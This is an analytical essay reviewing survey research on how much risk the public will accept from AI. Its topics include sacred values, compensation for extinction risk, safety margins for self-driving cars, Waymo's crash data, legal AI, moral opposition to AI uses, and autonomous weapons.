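The Swiss survey did not separate people who held safety sacred from people who merely disliked the idea of a waste store. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) drew a similar distinction in a dispute with far higher stakes. The study surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

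All participants opposed the compromises on offer, and some rejected any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This group, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

Each participant then judged one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the painful compromise. Another added a material benefit, and the last added a concession by the other side over something it held sacred. Three of the six sets of deals went as follows:

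| Participants | The compromise | Material benefit added | Symbolic concession added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
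| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |

The added benefit reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect. Among absolutists, it increased anger and support for violent resistance. Money had this effect, and so did a life free of war and terrorism, which was the added benefit in some versions.

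The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would react with intense anger and disgust. If 20% would have reacted that way to the deal alone, about 11% would have done so with the concession added. Among settlers, the concession cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters. Participants did not think it made the deal more likely to work, so they were apparently responding to the gesture itself.

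The deals were hypothetical and some of the effects were only marginally significant. Still, the participants came from representative samples of people living with the conflict, and Ginges and colleagues present the results as an answer to laboratory studies in which students gave up their sacred values fairly easily. Baron and Leshner's wheat survey is a study of that type. Absolutists may compromise less readily when the issue matters more in their own lives.

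Averages can hide this split. If money calms 70% of the public and angers the other 30%, a survey may show a modest rise in acceptance while opposition becomes more determined.

It is unclear what would count as a symbolic concession from an AI company. In the experiment, the adversary also gave up something it held sacred, but a company that gives up some revenue isn't giving up anything sacred. An apology for past incidents or a public acknowledgement that people are entitled to refuse the risk might come closer. Ginges and colleagues' results suggest that such gestures could persuade people whom money only angers, but the results come from a conflict between two peoples, and nobody has shown that they apply to a company and its bystanders.

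### What the public has been offered for AI

Recent proposals to share the gains from AI mostly respond to the loss of work. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for AI's economic effects that included national wealth funds with stakes in AI and taxes on the computation that AI uses. Senator Mark Kelly proposed in 2025 that AI companies pay into a fund for retraining workers and other public investments. In 2026 OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Supporters justify these schemes by pointing to lost wages or to profits that might otherwise go to a few owners, so we can't infer from public support for them how much risk of catastrophe people would accept in return.

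Liability and insurance can compensate for harm from AI. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers for harm caused by defective products. Some insurers have started to sell cover for failures of AI agents, mainly to businesses that use them. These arrangements pay only after an injury, to a victim who can prove a claim or a customer who bought a policy, so people who bear the risk but aren't harmed receive nothing.

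Unlike Wolfenschiessen's agreement, these schemes don't pay the public for bearing a risk. A dividend might be less welcome if a government presented it as payment for risk, because more people could see it as a bribe.

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested whether a dividend, a fund or an insurance scheme makes people more willing to accept a risk of catastrophe from AI. A useful experiment would describe the same risk to everyone and offer separate groups either nothing, cash, money for a public service that reduces the danger, or a right to refuse. Using separate groups would avoid the main weakness of the Swiss survey. The experiment would have to record how angry people are as well as how many accept.

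Payment may crowd out civic duty less for AI risk than it did in Switzerland. Half of the Swiss respondents were willing to take the waste without payment, presumably because they thought the country had to put it somewhere. Few people probably feel a civic duty to bear a risk from a product that a private company chose to build, so payment has less sense of duty to displace. But an offer of payment can make even people who feel no duty suspect a hidden danger or a bribe, and that suspicion could be stronger than it was in Switzerland.

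Data centre construction is the closest thing to a field test. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials rejected a proposed data centre in 2025, the developer sued, and the township settled. The settlement included about $14 million for fire services, farmland protection and community projects, and some residents kept protesting. Because of the lawsuit, it is impossible to tell what the money achieved. Neighbours of a data centre also worry mainly about noise, water and electricity bills, which are much more like the drawbacks of a landfill than the risk of a catastrophe.

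### Nobody can collect after an extinction

Liability works by making a developer pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a separate 1% chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per death, the developer's expected bill for the smaller accident is

0.01 × 1,000 × $10 million = $100 million

A developer would pay no compensation for causing human extinction, because no claimant, court or insurer would survive. The law would therefore give the developer a reason to prevent a smaller disaster but not extinction.

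The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. Courts would award extra damages in smaller AI accidents to reflect the uninsurable catastrophe that the developer had risked. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause and *q* the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit, the extra damages *D* would have to satisfy

*q* × *D* = *p* × *L*

If there is a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million, then *L* is $80 quadrillion and *p* × *L* is $80 billion. For a smaller accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the damages *D* would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Lower awards might still make developers more careful, but the money would go to that accident's victims, and everyone else who had faced the risk would receive nothing.

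A developer therefore has to pay people in advance to compensate them for a risk of extinction. For a one-in-a-million risk, the payment is $10 per person, or $80 billion in total. Multiplying by 5.1, the average WTA/WTP ratio for health and safety, raises the total to about $410 billion. For a 1-in-1,000 risk, even without that multiplier, the payment is $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in total, which is more than half of the world's annual output. These sums don't account for people who would refuse any payment.

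These figures are probably too low for another reason. A worker who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job knows that her family will keep the money if she dies. In an extinction her family would die too, so the money is worth less to her and she should ask for more.

The timing of payments also matters. A public wealth fund that invests for 20 years before paying its largest dividends will pay them only if people are still alive to receive them. Only money that people can spend before an extinction can compensate them for the risk of one during those years.

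## How safe must an AI system be before people accept its benefits?

Self-driving cars are the best-studied case of how safe the public thinks an AI system has to be. Researchers started asking people about them years before most could have seen one on the road. These cars offer the public safety rather than money. Human drivers kill people every day, and a machine that drives better would kill fewer, although some of the people it killed would have survived if a human had been driving.

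### Four to five times as safe

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) studied how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars would have to be. Their interviewers approached 499 people in China, in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and showed them statistics on road deaths. One group judged a series of risks from ordinary cars, and the other judged the same risks from self-driving cars. The annual risk of death ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. For each level, respondents picked one of four answers, from "never accept" to "fully accept".

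The researchers counted the two most favourable answers as acceptance. The share of people who accepted a risk fell as the risk rose, and closely followed the rule

share accepting = *a* − *b* × log(risk of death)

The estimates of *a* and *b* for each kind of car give the risk that a given share of people would accept from a human driver and from a machine, and we can then divide the first risk by the second. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

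| Deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that half would accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Risk that half would accept from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Actual road deaths | 188 | 85 |

Half of the Chinese respondents would accept about four times as many deaths from human drivers as from self-driving vehicles. The ratio averaged 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%. The ratios for injuries and property damage were smaller, between 2.4 and 4.0.

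The table also shows that actual road deaths in China were about 90 times the level that half of respondents would accept from human drivers. The survey covered deaths but not what people would give up by not driving, so its absolute figures are useless as a safety standard, and a government that enforced them would have to ban cars. The ratio between the figures for self-driving and human-driven cars is more believable, because both groups answered the same unrealistic question.

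Liu and colleagues then tested the ratio directly. Korean students imagined taking a taxi and rated how acceptable its risks were on a scale from 1 to 10. A human driver of average safety scored about 4.6 and an equally safe machine 4.0, while a machine five times as safe scored 4.6 again. This is consistent with the earlier result but doesn't establish the exact ratio, because nobody rated a machine two or three times as safe, which might have scored as high. Even the safest machine frightened the students more than the human driver did.

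In the two experiments with equally safe taxis, lower trust in the machine, but not greater fear, accounted for its lower acceptance. People may therefore demand a safety margin partly because they don't quite believe the safety claim. If so, better evidence of safety could reduce the margin they demand.

Peng Liu called the Chinese survey's results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* The Korean data make the ratio more credible, but neither sample was representative, and none of the respondents had experience with self-driving cars.

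### Everybody's own driving

Companies usually describe safety as the share of accidents a self-driving car would avoid. A car that avoids 10% of accidents is about 1.1 times as safe as the average driver, one that avoids half is twice as safe, and one that avoids 75% is four times as safe.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. Half gave the lowest level of safety at which they would ride in a self-driving car, and the other half did the same for riding with a human driver from a company such as Uber. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

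Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%, which implies being about three times as safe as the average driver. Someone who believes that would consider a car twice as safe as the average driver less safe than their own driving. People who rated their own driving more highly did demand a safer car.

Most people can be safer than the average driver if a small number of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of the crashes. Shariff and colleagues avoided this problem in a second survey, of 896 people, by asking respondents to rank their own safety against that of other drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers, whereas the median driver is safer than only about 50%.

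The third study tested whether correcting this belief would lower the demand. About half of 1,925 online participants learned that most people overrate themselves, with driving as one of the examples. They then placed themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for participants who weren't told this. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but the study found no significant change in what they required of self-driving cars.

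People who believe they are skilled drivers tend to demand safer self-driving cars, but that belief may not cause the demand. Some participants may simply have set both sliders high. On average, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Even after the correction, people were reluctant to trust a machine with a task they would trust to an equally safe stranger, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

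These findings, like those from China and South Korea, date from before self-driving cars were widely deployed, when news about them was bad. The third study ran in May 2018, about two months after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In American Automobile Association polls, the share of Americans who said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

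### The record of the robotaxis

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so their safety record can be compared with what people said they wanted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes involving cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

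Carrier Management (2026) gives the results for each city. The last column converts them to the measure in the Chinese and Korean surveys, using

times as safe = 1 ÷ (1 − share of crashes avoided)

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 4.2 |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 3.4 |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 1.5 |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher | 0.96 |
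| All four | 68% lower | 3.1 |

On this measure, Waymo reached the fourfold margin only in Phoenix. It did better on crashes that caused injuries. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 81% fewer of these, which makes Waymo about five times as safe. The overall figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

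Some of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers comes from where and how its cars drove. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo stayed off freeways during the study period, while 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happened there. Robotaxis also often drive empty, with no passenger who could be injured.

Liu and colleagues found the largest margin for deaths, and the study can't show whether Waymo meets it. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate from RAND, an American research organisation, that a reliable comparison of deaths would take billions of miles of driving. Companies can't drive that far with test vehicles, so nobody could have proved that the cars met the margin before the public used them. A government that required such proof before release would never have allowed the cars to be released, even though public use could provide the proof.

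Waymo's record is also weak evidence of how safe other companies' robotaxis are. IIHS had mileage data only for Waymo, and according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin.

Crash rates also miss some new kinds of problems. One malfunction can affect many robotaxis at once, while human drivers don't make the same mistake simultaneously in such numbers. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road. Waymo recalled vehicles after several drove into flooded streets. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

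### "We say 'when'"

At a technology conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, how society would react if one of the company's cars killed somebody. According to Futurism, she said she thought society would accept the death. She added that within the company "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'"

The Daily Dot reported that the remark struck many people as callous, though Mawakana had also said that society should hold companies to a high enough safety standard. People who condemned the hospital administrator for weighing a child's life against money might well react the same way to an executive who expects a death and plans for it. Her honesty is still useful to the public, since a company couldn't keep a promise that there would be no deaths. But her prediction isn't evidence that people will accept a death, because Waymo's business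 depends on the prediction being right.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports the company's account that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. Waymo claimed, based on its own analysis, that a human driver would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. The company notified the federal road safety regulator the same day, and the regulator said it would investigate.

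Semafor compares this with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. Regulators found discrepancies in what General Motors had reported about an accident, which contributed to its decision to close the project. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a company's survival may depend on both its accident rate and its candour after an accident.

A more serious case followed in October 2026, when a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing a California freeway on foot at about 2:35 a.m. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026), the driver told police that the car had been in self-driving mode. Video showed the car, traveling at 70 miles per hour, braking and swerving after the man stepped into its path. This was a private car with a driver, so the crash doesn't test Mawakana's prediction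 about robotaxis. A careful human driver might also have hit him, so a fatality count alone is weak evidence of how safe a self-driving system is.

In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, complains that people have expected machines to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. People are so used to judging by that toll that they no longer see it as a choice. Streetsblog drew another conclusion from the same study in its headline, that the human standard is far too low for judging a machine.

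### Has familiarity lowered the bar?

Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who were nervous getting into a self-driving car but soon felt comfortable, sometimes too comfortable. If distrust drives the demand for a safety margin, as the taxi experiments suggest, a few uneventful rides could reduce that demand.

But neither ridership nor surveys from before deployment can settle the question. People who order a robotaxi were probably the least worried already, and ridership figures leave out others on the road, such as cyclists. The earlier surveys recorded people's demands at only one stage of the technology. For a proper test, researchers would need to ask the same questions about acceptable deaths of residents of Phoenix or San Francisco and of similar people in cities without robotaxis, and repeat them as the cars arrived. They would also need to continue the surveys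 through a fatal accident, since the polls of 2017 and 2018 show that fear can rise quickly.

If people came to demand less safety from AI systems, that wouldn't always be a good sign, because they may have just grown used to the danger. A regulator should give weight to a change of mind based on evidence of safety, but not to one based on habit.

### Fifty lives a year

Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and self-driving cars would cause 50. If the public demands a fourfold improvement, it will wait until the cars would cause only 25, and 50 more people will die in each year of waiting than if it had accepted the earlier cars. If engineers need six years to reach that standard, the delay will cost 300 lives.

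A 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves estimated that releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years. Part of the estimated gain came from the data that cars collect on the road, which engineers need to improve them.

Liu and colleagues reply that the public might turn against cars that still crash often. In the example, early release saves 50 lives a year, while the better cars would save 75. If a backlash delayed the better cars by two years, 150 lives would be lost, as many as early release saves in three years. The public's reaction therefore matters even to someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

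Other people object that the number of deaths isn't all that counts. They have at least three further concerns:

- **Control.** The average driver includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. A sober driver whose own risk is only 40% of the average would raise it by a quarter by switching to a machine at 50%. For her, asking for a margin is simply prudent. But control can't explain everything, because passengers in Shariff and colleagues' surveys had no control over the human driver either, and still asked less of him.
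- **Blame.** A court can punish a reckless driver, but it is harder to say who is at fault when software makes the mistake. People also seem to resent harm from something that was supposed to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among 10,000 people, the second vaccine would protect 100 more and harm one.
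- **The distribution of victims.** Suppose that 80 of the 100 people whom human drivers kill are in cars and 20 are on foot, while the machines would kill 20 people in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths fall by half, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from a more relaxing journey, die half as often again as before.

These are good reasons to look beyond the total, but none of them shows that the machines must be four times as safe. A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise would protect pedestrians directly, and a law making the company liable would address some of the worry about blame. Neither would require everyone to wait for that level of safety.

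The multiple also requires a baseline. For self-driving cars, the baseline is the long and well-documented record of the human drivers they replace. An AI system that could help somebody release a new disease adds a danger with no comparable human record, and "four times as safe as before" has no useful meaning if the risk before was close to zero. The research on cars suggests that people will hold a machine to a stricter standard than a human, but it doesn't establish what the standard should be for such a system.

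### A chatbot instead of a judge

AI that gives legal advice is closer to the car, because it takes over work that people already do, with a known tendency to make mistakes. For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who both consult an AI tool about their rights. When the two fail to agree, they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

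Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the benefits of each use outweighed the risks. The averages were slightly favourable and nearly identical, at 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, although the European Union's AI Act classes mediation as high-risk and puts advice in a lower category.

People who thought AI recommendations were fair, unbiased and trustworthy were more likely to say that the benefits outweighed the risks. This view was the only consistent predictor in a regression that held people's other measured characteristics constant. Answers from people at the top of the five-point scale for this view were about 1.1 points higher for advice, and 1.3 points higher for mediation, than answers from people at the bottom. Confidence in the German legal system made no significant difference. Older and more right-leaning people were somewhat more favourable to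 AI advice, and answers differed slightly by education.

Together, these characteristics explained only about 11% of the variation in answers. The main result is also less informative than it looks, because believing that AI is fair and believing that its benefits outweigh its risks may both reflect the same general attitude.

In the survey, neither knowledge of AI nor frequent use of it significantly predicted acceptance. For mediation, the estimate is consistent with daily users scoring anywhere from the same as people who never use AI to about three-quarters of a point higher. Using a chatbot may make people more accepting, but the survey was too small to tell.

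Kieslich and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. Many would accept AI if, for example, a lawyer checked the advice or a human judge kept the final decision. Some would allow it in simple disputes like the one in the story. Others valued cheap advice for people who can't afford a lawyer, but worried that those who knew how to use the tools would gain an unfair advantage. Respondents also disagreed about whether AI would be neutral. Some expected it to be incorruptible, while others expected it to repeat whatever it was told. One respondent thought AI would miss the particulars of a case and concluded, "Cost and time savings do not outweigh this disadvantage."

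These conditions resemble the concerns about control and blame with cars. More accurate software wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a human judge, and a few people reject such uses whatever the benefit.

### What a rating leaves out

Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Germans to rate 71 possible applications and effects of AI. Perceived benefit was a stronger predictor of how highly people valued AI than perceived risk was. For everyday uses, offering larger benefits may therefore be the way for developers to win acceptance.

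Risk ratings don't show that people would accept a stated probability of harm if the benefit were large enough. Like Anthropic's "low", a respondent's rating has no unit, and two people who both call an application "risky" may be picturing different harms. A regression on such ratings shows how many points of value go with a point of risk, but nobody can convert a point of risk into a probability.

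The ratings also depend on what people imagine. Kieslich and colleagues note that respondents in Brauner and colleagues' survey saw an AI that decides legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit, whereas respondents in their own survey were mildly favourable to one that mediates a rent dispute. The two surveys used different questions, but a rent dispute is also much less alarming to picture than a criminal trial.

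Finally, people who agree that the benefits outweigh the risks are giving an opinion about AI in general or about a story. They haven't agreed to bear a particular risk themselves, and many might refuse to even when the average answer is 3.3. To learn what risks people would accept, a survey has to state the chance of harm, who would suffer it and what they would get in return, and then vary each of these. The Chinese and Korean surveys stated the chance of death but no benefit, and the German ones asked about benefits but didn't state the chance of harm.

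## How many people reject AI uses whatever the benefit?

An average rating of 3.3 out of 5 for AI mediators combines the views of people who would reject them however good they became with those of people who only think the software isn't good enough yet, so we can't tell from it how many people are in the first group.

Researchers call an objection performance-based if it depends on how well the technology works. Someone who distrusts an AI tax adviser because it makes mistakes should accept it once the mistakes stop. A better model won't remove an objection of principle, such as the belief that no machine should hear confessions. To separate the two, researchers usually ask people to imagine a much better version of the technology and see who still objects.

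### Better, cheaper and still unwelcome

In a 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School measured support for automation across almost the whole labour market. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults rated samples of jobs drawn from 940 occupations. They rated each job twice, first considering AI as it was at the time and then a hypothetical AI that did the work better than a person and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations in the first case and 58% in the second. Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is.

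The promise of better and cheaper AI did not make people more willing to let it replace clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Friis and Riley also built a scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is inherently wrong whatever its benefits. People tended to want humans to keep jobs involving caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. In a few other jobs, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner, AI's abilities exceed what people will allow. People would, however, let AI take over the work of cashiers and conveyor operators before it is able to do it.

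The figures of 30% and 58% are shares of occupations, so they don't measure how many people refuse. An occupation could count as supported even if a large minority of its raters would never accept the change. Friis and Riley describe the untouchable occupations as a small subset, so the remaining 42% are not all off limits. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, or about 25 per occupation. If 25 people split evenly over a job, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the overall pattern is much more reliable than the result for any single job.

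The meaning of "better than a person" is also unclear for some of this work. Employers want almost nothing from a data entry clerk beyond speed and accuracy. But a grieving man who visits a hospital chaplain may want the company of somebody who will also die one day, which no AI can provide, however skilled. He would say in a survey that he rejects an AI chaplain even if it outperforms a human one. The researchers would classify this as an objection on principle, although he rejects the AI because he thinks it can't do the job.

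### A majority of a minority

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies, including surveys of representative samples of Americans about uses such as AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of participants opposed it outright.

Most of these opponents gave answers that resemble Baron's signs of a protected value:

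- **Consequence insensitivity.** They would still oppose the use if it proved beneficial.
- **Quantity insensitivity.** A little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- **Universalism.** It is wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

A reader could easily take this to mean that most people reject AI on principle. The preprint's finding is about most opponents, and opponents were a minority for every use. The share of the whole sample that no benefit would move is

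share unmoved = share opposed × share of opponents who are unmoved

Because "most" means more than half, between 3% and 6% of everyone surveyed rejected the least opposed use whatever the benefit. For the most opposed use, the share was between 22% and 44%.

Even the lower figure for the least opposed use may be too high. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses and found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for chatbots.

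More people might refuse at least one use than refuse any particular use. Suppose 25% of the public opposes each of four uses. If the same people oppose all four, 25% oppose at least one. If opposition to each use is independent, 68% do (1 − 0.75⁴). The surveys suggest a share towards the lower end of this range, because people who condemned one use tended to condemn the others.

The news gives a different impression of how widespread moral opposition is. In an analysis of 69,890 American headlines from 2018 to 2024, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moral language was about as common for AI as for vaccines and genetically modified food, and that moral language about AI surged after ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E launched. But headlines reflect what editors choose to print. Michael Inzlicht, who co-authored the analysis, stresses in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's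 essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralise AI are a minority, despite the attention they get.

This minority may be growing. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But people can be angry about AI without holding a sacred value, for example over a lost job or a higher electricity bill.

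### One attitude or several objections

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people judge each use separately. The statistical model that best described their data had a single hidden score, a "latent factor", that influences a person's answers about every use. They infer that people have a general moral feeling about AI instead of weighing the risks and benefits of each use.

This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding that people object strongly to AI in a few jobs and accept it in many others. One person can be more hostile to AI than another in every job, while both object more to an AI therapist than to an AI cashier. Similarly, pupils who do well on one question in a maths exam tend to do well on the rest, so a single score describes them, even though some questions are much harder than others.

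It is harder to tell whether the hidden score reflects moral attitudes, because a single factor would also appear if people differed mainly in how much they trusted technology companies or how useful they had found chatbots. The model shows only that certain answers go together, so it can't establish that moral attitudes come first and people find arguments afterwards, although the earlier version of the preprint presented the factor as support for that idea.

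In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied why some uses are less acceptable than others. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI, from having a romantic relationship with a robot to letting AI set criminal sentences, and asked 589 Americans to judge 12 each. Participants marked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five qualities predicted very accurately how acceptable the public found each use.

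Only some of these complaints are about performance. A more reliable system is less risky and does more good, but a better-written AI love letter is just as dishonest. Some objections that technical improvements can't address may still have a remedy. For example, a law that held a company or a judge responsible for the AI's decisions could restore accountability without any change to the software.

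The reasons people give also don't show whether they would reject an AI use whatever its benefit. According to the preprint by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, people with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. They may feel the objection first and then look for respectable arguments, or they may have several objections and mention the one most likely to persuade a stranger. For example, someone may sincerely think both that AI art exploits painters and that it looks shoddy.

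### What would change your mind?

In *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) showed 197 participants five AI uses each, either replacements for jobs such as lawyer and telemarketer or personal health tools such as a nutrition planner. Participants said whether each use should exist, then explained in their own words why and under what condition they would switch to the opposite view.

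The researchers coded each judgment as 1 for yes and −1 for no, so an average of *m* corresponds to a share of (1 + *m*) ÷ 2 in favour. The averages were 0.68 for health tools and 0.18 for replaced jobs, so people favoured development in 84% and 59% of cases respectively. Support among the jobs ranged from 83% to 38%, with an AI elementary school teacher the lowest. Of the five jobs, only teaching involves looking after children, which may explain its low score, although the researchers didn't test this.

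Mun and colleagues then used a language model to sort the explanations into cost-benefit reasons ("it would save time") and rule-based reasons ("it would be inherently wrong"). The model's labels for these two categories agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators on 100 test answers. Rule-based reasons were common where people rejected a use. For instance, some participants regarded empathy as essential to being human and thought AI lacked it.

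This doesn't show that rules cause rejection. People who dislike a use may cite a principle to justify their view, and English has more ways to say that something is inherently wrong than to say that a use such as a nutrition planner is inherently right. A rule can also have exceptions. Participants who opposed a use had to complete a sentence that began by saying it should be developed "if...", which encouraged them to look for an exception, much as Baron and Leshner's challenges did. The sample was also small, with about 100 people for each group of uses.

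### Machines that kill without permission

If people reject any use of AI whatever the benefit, a weapon that chooses its own human targets is a likely candidate. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. It asked about six military uses of AI, three that involved lethal force and three that did not. Within each set, the AI either advised a human, acted with a human's approval or acted alone.

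Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as machines became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. The researchers also measured principled opposition, the belief that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who held this belief more strongly supported fully autonomous killing less, but the belief was not broadly associated with support for the six uses taken together.

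Beliefs about AI in general better predicted support for its military use. People who thought AI was beneficial were considerably more willing to see armies use it. People with hawkish foreign policy views were also more willing. This fits the idea that people have a general attitude to AI, though here the attitude is about whether AI is useful rather than whether it is moral.

People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may be especially anxious for her own country to have it before an enemy does. The finding is only a correlation, and people who follow the subject closely may see both more dangers and more uses. Still, a high risk rating does not necessarily mean that someone rejects the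 use.

Even opposition to autonomous weapons isn't always absolute. Jungherr and colleagues cite work by Horowitz and Maxey in which some opposition reflected moral conviction and some depended on how well the weapons would work. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues measured only moral opposition, so we can't tell from it how many opponents would change their minds for a weapon that killed fewer civilians.

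Keeping a human in charge meets the principled objection only if that person can actually control the system. Jungherr and colleagues note that an officer who approves strikes under time pressure may not understand what the system is doing or be able to stop it. The wish for a human decision-maker extends beyond war. The Rutgers survey found Americans somewhat comfortable with giving AI a role, but not with "letting it make the final call".

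### Up to 100% better

The studies so far describe the benefit vaguely, as "better" or "beneficial". Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in May that states the benefit in numbers. They planned to survey about 1,500 American adults, each considering either autonomous weapons or AI judges. For half, the AI would act alone, and for the other half, a human would authorise each decision or be able to override it.

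Participants first choose between humans and the AI when the results are equally good. The AI then improves by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and anyone who still refuses sees improvements of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Participants do this separately for performance (military success or public safety), fair treatment or the protection of civilians, and lower cost. Chan and Kurtis call people who reject every improvement in all three "never-switchers".

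Asking about each benefit separately could help distinguish a dislike of AI from a dislike of the exchange. Suppose 40% of participants would never accept autonomous weapons to save any amount of money, but only 15% would never accept them for any reduction in civilian deaths. Then at least 25% would reject a taboo trade-off (lives for money) but consider a tragic one (lives for lives). Those who refuse both would be more likely to have an absolute objection to the weapons themselves.

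Comparing the groups with and without human oversight would show how much of the refusal is about who decides. With 375 people in each of the four groups, an estimate of around 20% never-switchers would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large effect of oversight but not a small one.

Participants who never switched wouldn't necessarily reject AI whatever the benefit, because the largest improvement on offer was 100% and they might have accepted 300%. It is also hard to picture a court that treats people "100% more equally", and the registered list of questions doesn't include one about whether participants believed the improvements on offer.

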